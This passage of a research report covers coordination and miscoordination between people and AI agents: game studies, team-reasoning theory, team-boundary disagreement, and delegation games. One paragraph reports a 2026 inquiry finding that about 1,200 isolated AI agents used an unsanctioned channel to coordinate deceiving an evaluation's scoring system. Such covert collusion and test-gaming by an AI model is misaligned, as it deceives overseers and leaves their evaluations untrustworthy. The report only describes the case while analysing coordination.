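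Three participants scored 24 with Other-Play and still preferred SmartBot as strongly as the scale allowed. One of them scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

Some participants found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on working with it. One no longer saw any point in giving hints after the agent had ignored several. So low effort is not always a sign of a good partner. Giving up could easily cause miscoordination, but the evidence for it comes from participants' comments, and their scores with Other-Play were no worse.

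*Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) studied whether people also want a partner who means well. In three experiments, 501 people played the Coin Game with selfish agents, which took coins of either colour, or with prosocial agents, which had learned to leave the other player's coins alone. Some agents of each type made a random move half the time. Participants rated each agent's competence and its warmth, which reflects how well its goals seemed to align with their own.

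In the third experiment, 301 participants could play a second round with the same agent or play alone. Their ratings of the agent's warmth and competence predicted this choice better than their scores did, with a fit of 0.24 against 0.10 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Warmth accounted for the ratings' predictive power, since competence had no significant effect. In the other two experiments, people even tended to favour the agent that seemed less competent.

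The Coin Game is a poor test of whether people want more than a high team score, because players have separate scores and a selfish agent lowers its partner's. People may welcome a clumsy selfish agent simply because it takes fewer coins. But warmth still predicted people's choices after McKee and colleagues controlled for participants' scores. The third experiment also recorded whether people declined to play again, which matters more than a low rating because it ends the joint activity, however good the agent's plan.

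### Training with partners who have hidden preferences

People's ratings of a partner cannot establish that the partners' choices failed to fit together. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires on how cooperative a partner seems, using data from 409 participants, 94 of whom played Hanabi with a person and with two artificial agents. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 Overcooked players rated whether each agent "frequently got in my way". That item comes close to asking about miscoordination, but participants in Mayer and colleagues' experiment could have agreed with it even about the agent with the highest team score.

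Yu and colleagues also counted the ingredients that went into the pot. Earlier methods for Overcooked had trained an agent with a varied pool of partners, all of which tried to maximise the score. In a kitchen where the tomatoes were far away, every partner in one such pool learned to cook only onion soup. An agent trained with that pool then put onions into a pot that its partner was filling with tomatoes.

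Their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, adds partners with other preferences to the pool:

1. The researchers list events that a player might care about, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and give each a random weight. The weighted sum of these events is a hidden reward.
2. For each hidden reward, they train two agents together. One maximises the hidden reward and the other maximises the game score, until neither can gain much by changing its own behaviour.
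3. They count how often each agent with a hidden reward triggers each event. They keep a set of agents with very different counts, because near-duplicates slow the training.
4. They add agents that maximise the ordinary score, which make up half of the final pool of 36.
5. They train the final agent with partners drawn at random from the pool. It cannot see a partner's hidden reward, so it learns to respond to the partner's moves, without explicitly calculating which goal is most probable.

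The final agent still maximises the game score. It learns that some partners will insist on tomatoes, but their enjoyment is not part of its goal. That knowledge is enough to prevent miscoordination, as in the invented kitchen example. However, it would not give an agent in Mayer and colleagues' game any reason to leave targets for the person if taking them raised the team score.

The researchers tested the method with scripted partners and with 60 volunteers spread over five kitchens. The table shows the results for the kitchen with distant tomatoes.

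| Measure | Three earlier methods | Hidden-Utility Self-Play |
|---|---|---|
| Score with a script that keeps adding tomatoes | 15.6 to 23.3 | 277.9 |
| Wrong additions to a pot with tomatoes in it, playing with people | 0.37 to 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Correct additions to such a pot, playing with people | 0 | 1.41 |
| Score with people who preferred onions | 325.1 to 343.7 | 340.3 |

These figures are the clearest measurement of miscoordination in the studies of human preferences discussed here. An onion in a pot of tomatoes ruins the soup both for a player who wants points and for one who likes tomatoes. The new agent avoided many of these mistakes and lost little or nothing with people who preferred onions.

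The largest difference, however, comes from a scripted partner that never adapts. With people, even the earlier agents averaged fewer than one wrong addition. If the groups were equal, only about a dozen volunteers played in this kitchen. The researchers had also asked the volunteers to score as high as possible at this stage, so some may have followed the agent's lead and cooked onions, which would hide part of the problem.

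Some of the method's other gains have little to do with preferences. In a kitchen with three pots, the earlier agents mostly neglected the middle one. The new agent used it much more, which helps even partners with ordinary goals. It scored 382.5 with human partners, compared with at most 323.5 for the other agents.

When the volunteers could play freely, they ranked the new agent as the most helpful. *CooT* (2025) later compared that agent with three others, including one designed to adapt to a partner from the record of their recent play. Each of 36 participants played eight consecutive rounds with each agent, and 18 preferred the newer adaptive agent. This suggests that a varied training pool is not the only way to produce a good partner, though the votes don't show how much of the improvement came from accommodating people's goals.

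### Training an agent to serve the person's goals

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, changed the agent's goal as well as its partners. They used Honor of Kings, a battle game between teams of five, and asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a match. The five most popular goals were a high individual performance rating (the "MVP score"), taking part in the action, highlight moments, resources and victory. More players voted for the individual rating than for victory. But each player could vote for up to five goals, so the votes measure how many players cared about a goal, not how much they would sacrifice for it.

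The obvious method, rewarding the agent whenever the person achieves one of these goals, also gives the agent credit for successes the person would have had anyway. If a player would normally have five highlights, an agent that trails behind and does nothing still gets credit for all five. When Gao and colleagues tried this method, the agent followed its partner around for the whole match and won far fewer games.

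The researchers therefore rewarded only the improvement, which they call the human gain:

human gain = the person's expected success after the agent's action − the person's expected success with the original agent

Here "success" means progress towards the person's own goals. If the agent's help raises the number of highlights from five to seven, the gain is two, and if it only watches, the gain is zero. The training has two stages.

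In the first stage, an agent that already plays well teams up with a model of a human player. The agent's behaviour stays fixed while a neural network learns to estimate the human model's expected success from each situation. These estimates are the baseline.

In the second stage, the agent resumes learning. For each of its actions, the researchers calculate the gain over the baseline. A second network learns the average of the positive gains, and training makes the agent more likely to choose actions with gains above this average. Training combines this signal with the usual one for winning and gives the person's goals twice the weight. Half of the training takes place in agent-only teams, which helps the agent retain its ability to win.

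Gao and colleagues tested the result with the same 30 players, half in the top 1 per cent of players and half in the top 30 per cent. Each played 20 matches.

| Average result | Top 1%: original agent | Top 1%: human-gain agent | Top 30%: original agent | Top 30%: human-gain agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| Individual rating | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
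| Participation rate | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |

Players in both groups did better on all four personal goals with the human-gain agent and rated it higher overall, but they won less often with it. If they split their matches equally between the two agents, each win rate comes from 150 matches, and the gaps are eight wins in one group and six in the other, which could be due to chance. But the human-gain agent also won slightly less often in 10,000 simulated matches, so the lower win rate is probably real.

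The study shows a trade-off between goals but does not measure miscoordination. In one situation, the original agent competed with a participant for a monster that provides resources, and the participant lost it. The human-gain agent let the participant have it. The original agent's choice may have been better for winning, so the participant's disappointment does not prove that the team miscoordinated.

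The human-gain agent also treats everyone as if they had the same four personal goals. A player who only wants to win would be better off with the original agent. As a partial remedy, Gao and colleagues suggest that the agent serve the personal goals only when it estimates that the team's prospects are above a threshold. The right threshold depends on how much the player cares about winning, which someone still has to find out.

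### Different goals, unfamiliar conventions or poor play

A sceptic could argue that people only want a high score, and that they dislike some agents because they haven't learned to play with them or think the agents play badly. The Hanabi results fit this explanation well. Human players often agree on conventions before a game, but nobody explained Other-Play's conventions to the participants. Some versions of the agent use a colour hint to signal that they will discard their fifth card.

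In the 2021 experiment, experts disliked Other-Play much more than novices did. Unfamiliarity with the agent's conventions can explain this, because experts rely more on the usual ones, but unfamiliarity with Hanabi cannot. Participants in the 2025 experiment rated SmartBot and Other-Play similarly. The experiment's report presents this as support for the 2021 result, although the 2021 participants had clearly preferred SmartBot. A smaller share of experts in the 2025 experiment might account for the difference, since the 2021 novices had rated the two agents about equally.

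Visible mistakes also affected people's opinions in the 2025 study. Participants could press a button when a move seemed questionable. Of the presses made after the agent played a card, 43 per cent were for cards the agent should have known it could not play. Some of the highest ratings went to agents trained with off-belief learning, a method that avoids relying on arbitrary conventions. These agents also scored well with copies of themselves. People who want a high score and judge a partner by its visible moves could have given all these ratings, so the Hanabi studies are better evidence of mismatched conventions and doubts about skill than of mismatched goals.

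Mayer and colleagues' results are harder to explain in this way. With few targets on the screen, participants rated the Ignorant agent as competent as two of the more considerate agents. They also said they understood its intentions as well as any other agent's, yet they chose it least often. They had played only one round with it, so their feelings might have changed with practice, but neither confusion nor poor play accounts for the choice. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, players in the top 1 per cent preferred an agent that won fewer of their matches, which lack of skill cannot explain.

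The evidence from Overcooked fits both players who have a different goal and players who act from habit or by mistake. Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward makes it a best choice. This makes their method very general, but it also means that a hidden reward can represent a habit or a mistake. A player who adds tomatoes may like tomatoes, or may not have noticed that onion soup is faster. An agent that adapts will save the soup in either case. To find out which players have a different goal, an experimenter could explain that onion soup earns more, pay players for every point, and count how many still add tomatoes.

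## Disagreement about who belongs to the team

Partners can also fail to coordinate when they score outcomes with the same formula but apply it to different sets of people. The cook who wanted tomato soup and the agent who kept adding onions did not have this problem, because they agreed that the team was the two of them.

### A third party affected by the choice

The game below is an example constructed for this report. A and B each run half of a computer system, and each must choose a time, X or Y, to take their half offline for repairs. The repairs work only if both choose the same time. X is slightly better for A and B, but Y is much better for C, who uses the system and has no say in the decision.

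| Choices | A's payoff | B's payoff | C's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose X | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Both choose Y | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Different times | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose both partners want the highest summed payoff. A thinks the team is A and B, so X scores 6, Y scores 4, and A chooses X. B thinks C belongs too, so X still scores 6 but Y scores 8, and B chooses Y. Because their choices differ, the repairs fail and everyone gets nothing.

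Switching to mutual advantage doesn't help. If gains are measured from 0, X gives A and B their full possible gain and Y gives them two thirds of it, so a team of two prefers X. In a team of three, X scores 0 because C gains nothing, while Y still scores 2/3. Ranking the times by the smallest payoff or by the product of the payoffs also puts X first for two members and Y first for three. A and B could therefore agree completely on the formula and still choose different times.

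This is miscoordination, because A and B would both have gained if either had given way, and C would have lost nothing. But the formula affects how willing B is to give way. If B adds payoffs and learns that A will not move, B should switch to X, which scores 6 instead of 0. If B pursues mutual advantage for all three, joining A at X and failing to coordinate both score 0, since C gets nothing either way. B then needs another rule to choose between them, such as preferring an outcome that helps some members and harms none.

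Uncertainty about each other's choice can make the partners less likely to coordinate. Suppose each adds up the payoffs of everyone they count as a team member, and thinks the other is equally likely to choose X or Y. A counts two members and expects an average total of 3 from X and 2 from Y, so A chooses X. B counts three members and expects 3 from X and 4 from Y, so B chooses Y. A would switch to Y only if A thought B was more than 60 per cent likely to choose it, and B would switch to X only if B thought A was more than 57 per cent likely to choose it.

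Partners can miscoordinate even if they agree that C is a member, because they may give C's payoff different weights. If a partner gives it a weight of w, X scores 6 and Y scores 4 + 4w, so Y is better when w is above one half. Partners with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 might both say they care about C but would still choose different times.

### Interests, actions and beliefs

"Who is on the team?" can mean whose interests count, whose actions the partners can rely on when they plan, or who each partner believes the other includes in the team. Partners may agree on one of these and disagree on another.

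C has interests in the outcome but takes no action. A partner who thinks the team's goal should cover everyone affected will include C. Sugden's account of mutual benefit suggests excluding C. In his snowdrift example, he denied that two diggers and an idle driver were benefiting each other, because the diggers gained nothing from the idle driver's part in the plan. A and B likewise gain nothing from C's part. The partners may therefore disagree about whether C is a member or a bystander, though both have a reasonable view of what membership means.

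Disagreement about who will help can cause failure even if everyone's interests count. Imagine three colleagues who could move a piano, which takes three people, or a table, which takes two. They all agree that moving the piano would be better. One colleague expects everybody to help and goes to the piano. Another knows that the third doesn't intend to help and goes to the table. Neither object gets moved because each has only one person to move it.

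Gold and Sugden write S for the group that team reasoners identify with and T for the people who actually identify with it. In the philosopher Donald Regan's cooperative utilitarianism, each person should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to bring about the best consequences, given what the non-cooperators will do. Here S is all of humanity, but T contains only the people who follow Regan's theory. Bacharach called this kind of thinking restricted team reasoning. The members of T treat the behaviour of non-members as fixed and look for the best combination of their own actions. They need to agree on who is in T, which the two colleagues above did not do.

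Partners can also miscoordinate when one is mistaken about whom the other counts as a member of the team. Suppose A and B both include C in the team and judge outcomes by the sum of the members' payoffs, so both prefer Y. But A wrongly thinks that B cares only about the two of them and will choose X. A chooses X to match, B chooses Y, and everyone gets nothing, even though A and B agree about the team's goal and its members.

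Even partners who know they disagree about who belongs to the team may fail to coordinate. Suppose A counts two members, which favors X, and B counts three, which favors Y. If each defers to the other, A chooses Y and B chooses X. They also need to know which of them will give way.

### The chance that a partner identifies with the group

A person often can't tell whether a partner sees the situation as a problem for "us". Bacharach thought that whether someone sees it this way depends on framing, the set of concepts a person uses to think about a decision. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one player may notice that both gain from cooperating, while another may notice that their partner could double-cross them, which may prevent them from identifying with the pair.

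Bacharach used ω for the probability that a given player identifies with the group. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players who don't identify with the group decide as individuals and defect. Those who do look for the plan with the highest average team score, allowing for the chance that some players won't follow it. Bacharach called this circumspect team reasoning.

Let uC be the team's score if both cooperate, uD its score if both defect, and uF its score if only one cooperates. If the plan is for everyone who identifies to cooperate, the average score is:

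ω² × uC + 2ω(1 − ω) × uF + (1 − ω)² × uD

The three terms cover the cases in which both players identify, only one does, and neither does. A plan to defect gives uD for certain. Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, simplifies the comparison by setting uC to 1 and uD to 0, and considers values of uF below 0. Cooperation is then at least as good as defection if ω² + 2ω(1 − ω)uF is not negative. Dividing by ω and rearranging gives the threshold:

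ω ≥ 2uF / (2uF − 1)

For uF = −1, the threshold is 2/3. If ω is 0.8, the plan to cooperate scores an average of 0.64 − 0.32 = 0.32, so team reasoners should cooperate. If ω is 0.5, the plan averages 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, so they should defect for the team's sake. A plan in which only one player cooperates is never best here, because its average score, ω times uF, is below zero.

If a lone cooperator leaves the team no worse off than mutual defection would (uF ≥ uD), the threshold disappears, and team reasoners should cooperate however unlikely their partner is to do the same.

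The team's goal affects how much trust its members need in order to cooperate. In Gold and Sugden's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner who averages the payoffs scores mutual cooperation at 8, mutual defection at 6 and lone cooperation at 5. This makes uF −1/2 on Gold's scale and the threshold for ω 1/2. A partner who goes by the smaller payoff scores the same outcomes at 8, 6 and 0, which makes uF −3 and raises the threshold to 6/7. If both think ω is 0.7, the partner who averages will cooperate and the other will defect. They agree that mutual cooperation is best and on how likely it is, but disagree about how bad it would be if only one of them cooperated.

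Bacharach offered his model to explain why many people cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas while many others defect. The usual cooperation rate of 40 to 50 per cent limits what the team's goal could be. Suppose that everyone who identifies with the pair cooperates, nobody else does, and the players estimate ω correctly. Cooperation is then best for the team only if uF is at least −1/3 when ω is 0.4, or at least −1/2 when ω is 0.5. If uF were −1, the model would predict no cooperation at either value of ω.

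Bacharach assumed that people who frame a problem as "ours" also get a sense of how likely others are to frame it that way. The value of ω then becomes common knowledge among those who share the frame. Gold and Sugden illustrate this kind of knowledge with an underground organisation in which each member knows only a few of the others but knows that all of them have taken the same oath.

This assumption rules out a likely source of failure. If uF is −1 and two partners put ω at 0.6 and 0.7, the first will defect and the second will cooperate. Bacharach also recognised that people can identify with a group without then reasoning as a team. If identifying with the group and then reasoning as a team each have a probability of 0.8, ω is only 0.64, just below the threshold.

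Partners who agree on ω could still calculate differently. Bacharach's formula includes the possibility that the reasoner does not identify with the group, although anyone doing the calculation knows that they do. Leaving out that possibility gives cooperation an average score of ω + (1 − ω)uF, and lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2 when uF is −1. This change is not part of Bacharach's theory. But if ω were 0.6, a partner who made it would cooperate while one who followed Bacharach's formula would defect.

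### Sugden's demand for assurance

A circumspect team reasoner may cooperate and then find that the other player defected, which Gold calls being "suckered". Sugden objects to this risk because he developed his theory to explain cooperation for mutual advantage, and he thinks team reasoning should not leave anyone who uses it worse off by their own standards. Bacharach set no such limit. He thought group identification might explain why some members of nationalist movements are ready to die for the cause.

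In Sugden's version, called mutually assured team reasoning, people do their part only if they have reason to believe that the others identify with the group, accept its objective and reason in the same conditional way. The condition refers to itself, but Gold and Sugden argue that it is not circular. They compare it to a treaty that takes effect once a certain number of countries have ratified it. A country that ratifies early is committed from that moment, but it has no obligations under the treaty until enough others have ratified.

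Public promises or long experience of how people behave can assure someone that everyone else will do their part. But Gold points out that people with this assurance must still decide whether they want to reason as a team.

Suppose a circumspect reasoner plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with someone who follows Sugden's version. Both identify with the pair and accept the same team goal, with uF at −1, and both think ω is 0.8. The circumspect reasoner cooperates because 0.8 is above the threshold. The partner lacks assurance despite the good odds, and so decides as an individual and defects.

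| Pair | Choices | Team's score |
|---|---|---|
| Two circumspect reasoners | Both cooperate | 1 |
| Two who need assurance and lack it | Both defect | 0 |
| One of each | One cooperates, one defects | −1 |

The mixed pair scores lower than either matched pair, so its result is the worst for the team by a standard both players accept. This is not miscoordination in the strict sense, because the defector receives the highest individual payoff in the game. The circumspect reasoner may wrongly conclude that the partner never cared about the team.

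More information might not help the mixed pair. Even if the partner learns for certain that the circumspect reasoner will cooperate, Sugden's condition, read literally, also requires that reasoner to demand assurance, which they do not. The partner therefore still has no instruction to cooperate. A looser condition, that others will reliably do their part, would avoid this odd result. In everyday life the difference may not matter much, because a record of cooperation looks the same whichever theory people follow.

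Demanding assurance does less harm in Hi-Lo. A player who lacks assurance but thinks the partner is equally likely to choose Hi or Lo will still choose Hi, because it has the higher expected payoff for that player. The two kinds of reasoner clash mainly in games where a player who cooperates alone ends up worse off.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert's theory largely removes the uncertainty about who will take part. She holds that people form a group by exchanging commitments, so the people who identify with the group are those who made the commitments, provided they keep their word. The exchange can begin with an invitation as simple as "Would you like to dance?" But if A and B exchange commitments, they learn only that they can rely on each other, and they still have to agree on whether C's interests count.

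### Boundary disagreement in software teams

Workplace teams can have boundary mismatches even when they have an official list of members. Mortensen (2014), in *Constructing the Team*, studied 38 formally defined software and product development teams. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, his business school's publication, he reports some disagreement about membership in 32 of them (84 per cent).

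This figure includes disagreements between managers and team members as well as disagreements among members. It measures how common disagreement was, not how serious, so a single disputed name might be enough for a team to be counted.

Mortensen had found something similar in his doctoral research, which he described to the McGill Reporter in *Team Player* (2003). He asked employees in 43 teams of four to 20 people to identify their managers and colleagues. In every team, some answers differed. In follow-up interviews, people were sure that they knew who was on their team and that nobody disagreed. They were like a team reasoner who wrongly takes the group's membership to be common knowledge and so has no reason to check it.

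Mortensen links the disagreement in the 38 teams to three features of modern work: teams are spread over different places, share members with other teams, and add and drop people one at a time as their skills are needed. In the earlier research, he also attributed it to how members depended on each other and how work passed between them.

His INSEAD article opens with Abe, a product developer, presenting his team's new project to the company's board. The board turns it down, and Abe's teammates complain that he left out some of their most important arguments. Abe had asked everyone he thought was on the team for comments, but the missing arguments came from Chris and Denise, who he didn't think were members. Abe and his teammates all wanted the board's approval, but they disagreed about whose contributions the plan should include. The story does not show whether the missing arguments would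 have changed the board's mind.

In the 2003 interview, Mortensen said that teams with boundary disagreement tended to have more interpersonal conflict and a weaker shared identity. They also found it harder to build a memory of who knows what. The 2014 paper examines how boundary disagreement affects performance through the way a team thinks and remembers as a group. It is hard to separate cause from effect in data of this kind, since conflict might also lead people to leave each other off their lists.

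Team boundaries can affect what information people pass on even when nobody disputes who belongs to which team. *Identity Assymetries* (2023) names social identity as a key influence on how well separate teams coordinate and share information. It cites hospital research in which gaps in the information passed between medical teams during patient handoffs led to harm.

Mortensen thinks repeating the official list of members won't solve the problem, because people act on a mental picture of the team built from daily experience. He recommends bringing everyone together to discuss how their pictures differ. He also advises managers to let some differences remain, because they can bring more points of view into the team and protect part of it when something disrupts the rest.

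This advice suits work in which people can contribute separately, such as collecting ideas for a product. It works poorly for A and B, because their repairs fail unless they choose the same time. They could keep disagreeing about C but would still need to agree on X or Y.

It may be a mistake to assume that teams have sharp boundaries. *Rethinking Teams* argues that the line between members and non-members has blurred in many workplaces, and proposes thinking of teams as changing hubs of participants. That may describe modern work better, but partners who have to choose an action can still disagree about how much weight to give a participant, as in the example with weights of 0.4 and 0.6.

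### Group identification among strangers and friends

Mortensen's surveys show who people think is on their team, but not whether those people reason as a team. In two experiments, Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022, *Testing team reasoning*) examined how the two are related. To measure group identification, they showed participants pairs of circles that overlapped by different amounts and asked them to choose the pair that best described their relationship with their partner.

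Before giving this rating, the partners played coordination games with cards. They could see how many points each card was worth, but they couldn't communicate, and the cards appeared in a different order on each screen. They earned the points only if both picked the same card. One set had three cards worth 10, two worth 9 and one worth 1. Partners who both aim for a 10 match a third of the time and earn 3.3 points on average. If both aim for a 9, they match half the time and earn 4.5. If both pick the 1, they always match but earn only 1 point. A team reasoner who wants the highest average payoff therefore picks a 9.

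The researchers ran the first experiment online with 632 students. They tried to make half of the students identify with their partner. These participants counted words such as "we" and "our" in a text, learned that their partner shared their nationality and political preference, and faced a lottery in which the partners won or lost together. The other half counted words such as "they" and "their" and faced separate lotteries.

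The attempt failed, as average closeness was 3.28 in the first group and 3.12 in the second, and a statistical comparison favoured no effect by about eight to one. The first group did not make more team-reasoning choices either. Across all participants, however, those who felt closer to their partner made somewhat more of these choices (a correlation of 0.18).

In the second experiment, 220 people came to a laboratory with a friend and played either with that friend or with a stranger. Friends felt much closer to each other than strangers did (4.53 against 2.20). But both groups made about ten team-reasoning choices in the 20 games, and friends matched no more often than strangers. The correlation between closeness and team-reasoning choices was 0.25 among strangers and 0.07 among friends. This difference is uncertain because it was statistically significant in only one of the researchers'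 two models.

Thom and colleagues also grouped participants by their overall pattern of choices, and classified 46.4 per cent of those playing with strangers as team reasoners, compared with 20.6 per cent of those playing with friends. Friends seem to have reasoned individually, by guessing what their partner would do. They guessed poorly: their estimates of whether their partner cared more about matching or about points showed no positive relationship with what the partners reported about themselves.

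Feeling close to a partner is therefore a poor sign that someone will ask "What should we do?" They may care a great deal about the partner and still treat the two of them as separate decision-makers. These results also give little support to the idea that calling people partners, or pointing out what they have in common, will make them reason as a team.

Thom and colleagues found only modest correlations, which account for about 3 and 6 per cent of the variation in choices. They measured closeness after the games, so playing may have influenced the answers. Every game had just two players with identical interests, and nobody could disagree about who was affected. The researchers cite other experiments in which closeness helped people cooperate when their interests partly conflicted, perhaps because people who like each other are more generous.

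### Boundaries in the behaviour of AI agents

Designers can specify who belongs to an artificial agent's team, but the agent may act as if the team had different members. In Mayer and colleagues' experiment, the person's points counted towards the team's score, but the Ignorant agent's plan ignored the person's actions. This kind of mismatch does not always reduce the score, as the results with few targets on the screen showed.

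Agents may also form a group that nobody intended. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry into one such case by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. It reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents running in separate, isolated environments used an unsanctioned channel and coordinated efforts to deceive an evaluation's scoring system. Coordination alone does not establish that the agents reasoned as a team, but it does show that agents run separately can still act together.

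## Agents that act for different users

Suppose Ana and Ben want to meet, and each asks a software agent to arrange a time. The agents may disagree about which of these four parties form a team.

Each agent may think its team includes only itself and its own user. It then seeks the best result for that user and treats the other pair as part of its surroundings. The two agents may instead form a team without their users, with a goal such as getting a meeting into both calendars. Or they may treat all four parties as one team, whose goal combines the payoffs of the two users, Ana and Ben. If the agents have no interests of their own, this larger team ranks the outcomes exactly as a team of just Ana and Ben would. The agents still belong to it because the plan depends on their actions.

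### A scheduling game

In this invented example, each agent must name one of two slots without consulting the other. Ana and Ben meet only if the agents name the same slot.

| | Ben's agent: slot 1 | Ben's agent: slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent: slot 1 | 5, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Ana's agent: slot 2 | 0, 0 | 3, 4 |

The payoffs are the users', with Ana's listed first. Two agents that maximise the sum of the users' payoffs both choose slot 1, which totals 8 rather than 7. Multiplying the payoffs also favours slot 1, by 15 to 12, and so does mutual advantage, by 3/4 to 3/5. Only comparing the smaller payoffs gives a tie, at 3. Agents that count both users will therefore rarely choose different slots because they use different formulas, so the example mostly isolates the question of who is on the team.

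If each agent insists on its own user's favourite, they name different slots and both users get nothing. Insisting is a poor way to be loyal, because Ben would rather meet in slot 1 than not meet. Ben's agent should name slot 1 if it thinks the chance that Ana's agent will do so is above 4/7, and Ana's agent should name slot 1 if it thinks the chance that Ben's agent will do so is above 3/8. Each agent's best choice depends on which slot it expects the other agent to name, and loyalty gives neither of them a reason to expect one slot over the other.

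The agents could also randomise. In the mixed equilibrium, Ana's agent names slot 1 with probability 4/7 and Ben's agent names it with probability 3/8. They name the same slot only 48 per cent of the time. Ana's expected payoff is 5 × 3/8, or about 1.9, and Ben's is 3 × 4/7, or about 1.7. Agreeing on either slot would give each of them at least 3.

If the team were just the two agents and its goal were a confirmed booking, both slots would be equally good, and the agents would instead need a convention, such as taking the earlier one. If there were also a slot at six in the morning worth only 1 to each user, the agents would count that booking as a success too, and might choose it because both calendars are empty at that hour.

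The next table shows what happens when the agents disagree about who is on the team. A "joint" agent adds up both users' payoffs and assumes that its partner does the same. A "stubborn" agent always names its own user's favourite slot.

| Ana's agent | Ben's agent | Slots named | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Joint | 1 and 1 | 5, 3 |
| Stubborn | Joint | 1 and 1 | 5, 3 |
| Joint | Stubborn | 1 and 2 | 0, 0 |
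| Stubborn | Stubborn | 1 and 2 | 0, 0 |

Ana's agent names slot 1 in every row because the joint plan happens to suit Ana, so nobody could tell from its choice whether it was trying to help Ben.

### The case for loyalty

In the scheduling game, a joint team looks attractive because Ben gives up only one point for a meeting worth two more to Ana. But suppose Ben told his agent to keep slot 1 free if possible, because he likes to collect his daughter from school then. A joint agent would give that time away. Ben asked for help with his own calendar, and he may never learn that the agent weighed Ana's convenience against his instruction.

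More is at stake when the agents negotiate a price. A buyer might be willing to pay up to $100 for something that its owner would sell for as little as $60. The two gain $40 between them at any price in that range. At $65 the buyer gains $35 and the seller $5, while at $95 these gains are reversed. A buyer's agent that maximizes the sum of the two gains has no reason to prefer $65 to $95. It also has no reason to hide the buyer's limit if revealing it would speed up the sale. An agent loyal to the seller could then ask for nearly $100. Summed payoff failed in the same way in Sugden's Trust Game, where the total was the same whether or not player B returned anything.

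Mutual advantage gives the buyer more protection, because it divides the gain equally and sets the price at $80. But the buyer might have paid less with an agent that bargained hard. The equal split also depends on what each side reports. If the buyer's agent claims a limit of $80, the midpoint falls to $70.

Loyalty has a drawback too, because two loyal agents still need a way to choose between the slots. The two positions can agree, though, since a loyal agent takes its goal from its user. If Ben tells his agent to find the time that suits him and Ana best overall, loyalty requires the agent to maximise their total. The objection to a joint agent is strongest when the agent adds people to the team without its user's permission.

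### Delegation games

If Ana and Ben fail to meet, one of their agents may have ignored its user's wishes, or both agents may have been faithful but failed to work together. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes these failures formally. In a delegation game, each principal (here, a user) has one agent, and only the agents act. Each combination of their actions determines separate payoffs for the agents and the principals. A control problem arises when an agent does not act in line with its principal's preferences. A cooperation problem arises when the agents reach a poor joint outcome, which can happen even if each is faithful.

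In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. The motorway is worth 6 to each car and the beachfront 2, with a penalty of 2 or 3 if both take the same route. A car that takes the motorway when its passenger wanted the view has a control problem. If both cars take the motorway and cause congestion, they have a cooperation problem. Neither car can solve it alone, because a crowded motorway is still worth at least 3, compared with 2 for an empty beachfront road.

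Sourbut and colleagues divide each problem into alignment (what the parties want) and capability (how well they pursue it). This gives four measures, each from 0 to 1.

| Measure | What it compares | Meaning of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | An agent's preferences and its principal's | They are identical |
| Individual capability | An agent's action and its best response to the others | It responds as well as possible |
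| Collective alignment | Each agent's preferences and the agents' overall welfare | All the agents want the same thing |
| Collective capability | The agents' welfare and what they would get in the worst equilibrium | They do as well together as their individual skill allows |

Individual alignment is 1 minus half the distance between the agent's payoffs and the principal's. Both sets of payoffs are first put on a common scale, so that multiplying all of one party's payoffs by a positive number makes no difference. Individual capability is how far the agent got from the worst to the best payoff it could have received, given what the others did.

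The scheduling game has a collective alignment of about 0.74 under the scaling that Sourbut and colleagues used in their experiments. The agents' goals are mostly the same, because both lose if their users don't meet. In the mixed equilibrium, their individual capability is 1, since neither could do better by changing only its own strategy, but their collective capability is 0. If both insist on their favourites, their individual capability also falls to 0, because each gets nothing when switching would have earned 3. The measure therefore counts insisting as a lack of individual skill, even if a user ordered the agent to insist.

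Sourbut and colleagues prove that even when every agent is perfectly faithful to its principal and individually capable, the only equilibrium can lose the principals almost all the value they could have achieved. For example, consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each principal 99, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defection gives the defector's principal 100 and the other 0. Two agents that faithfully maximise their own principals' payoffs both defect, so each principal gets 1 instead of 99.

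Similar preferences don't guarantee a good outcome either. In Hi-Lo, agents with identical payoffs can settle on the worse equilibrium. The proof gives a stronger result, using a family of games that each have only one equilibrium. As the number of available actions grows, the agents' preferences become almost identical, yet the equilibrium still loses nearly all the welfare at stake.

Even faithful agents that cooperate perfectly may not maximise the users' total payoff. They maximise the total of their own payoffs, which depends on each agent's scale, as it did in the concert game. For example, if Ben's agent tripled his payoffs, the pair would choose slot 2. The result is always Pareto efficient for the users, but it maximises their total only if the agents' scales are in the same proportion as the users'.

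The main theorem puts a limit on how much the principals can lose:

principals' loss ≤ misalignment + r × [mistakes + (1 − CC) × (w* − w₀)] + remainder

The loss is the principals' highest possible average payoff minus the average payoff they got. The misalignment term grows as the agents' preferences diverge from their principals'. The mistakes term is the welfare the agents may lose by responding imperfectly to each other. CC is the agents' collective capability, w* is their highest possible average payoff, and w₀ is their average payoff in the worst equilibrium. r converts the agents' scale into the principals', and the remainder accounts for agents whose scales differ in other proportions.

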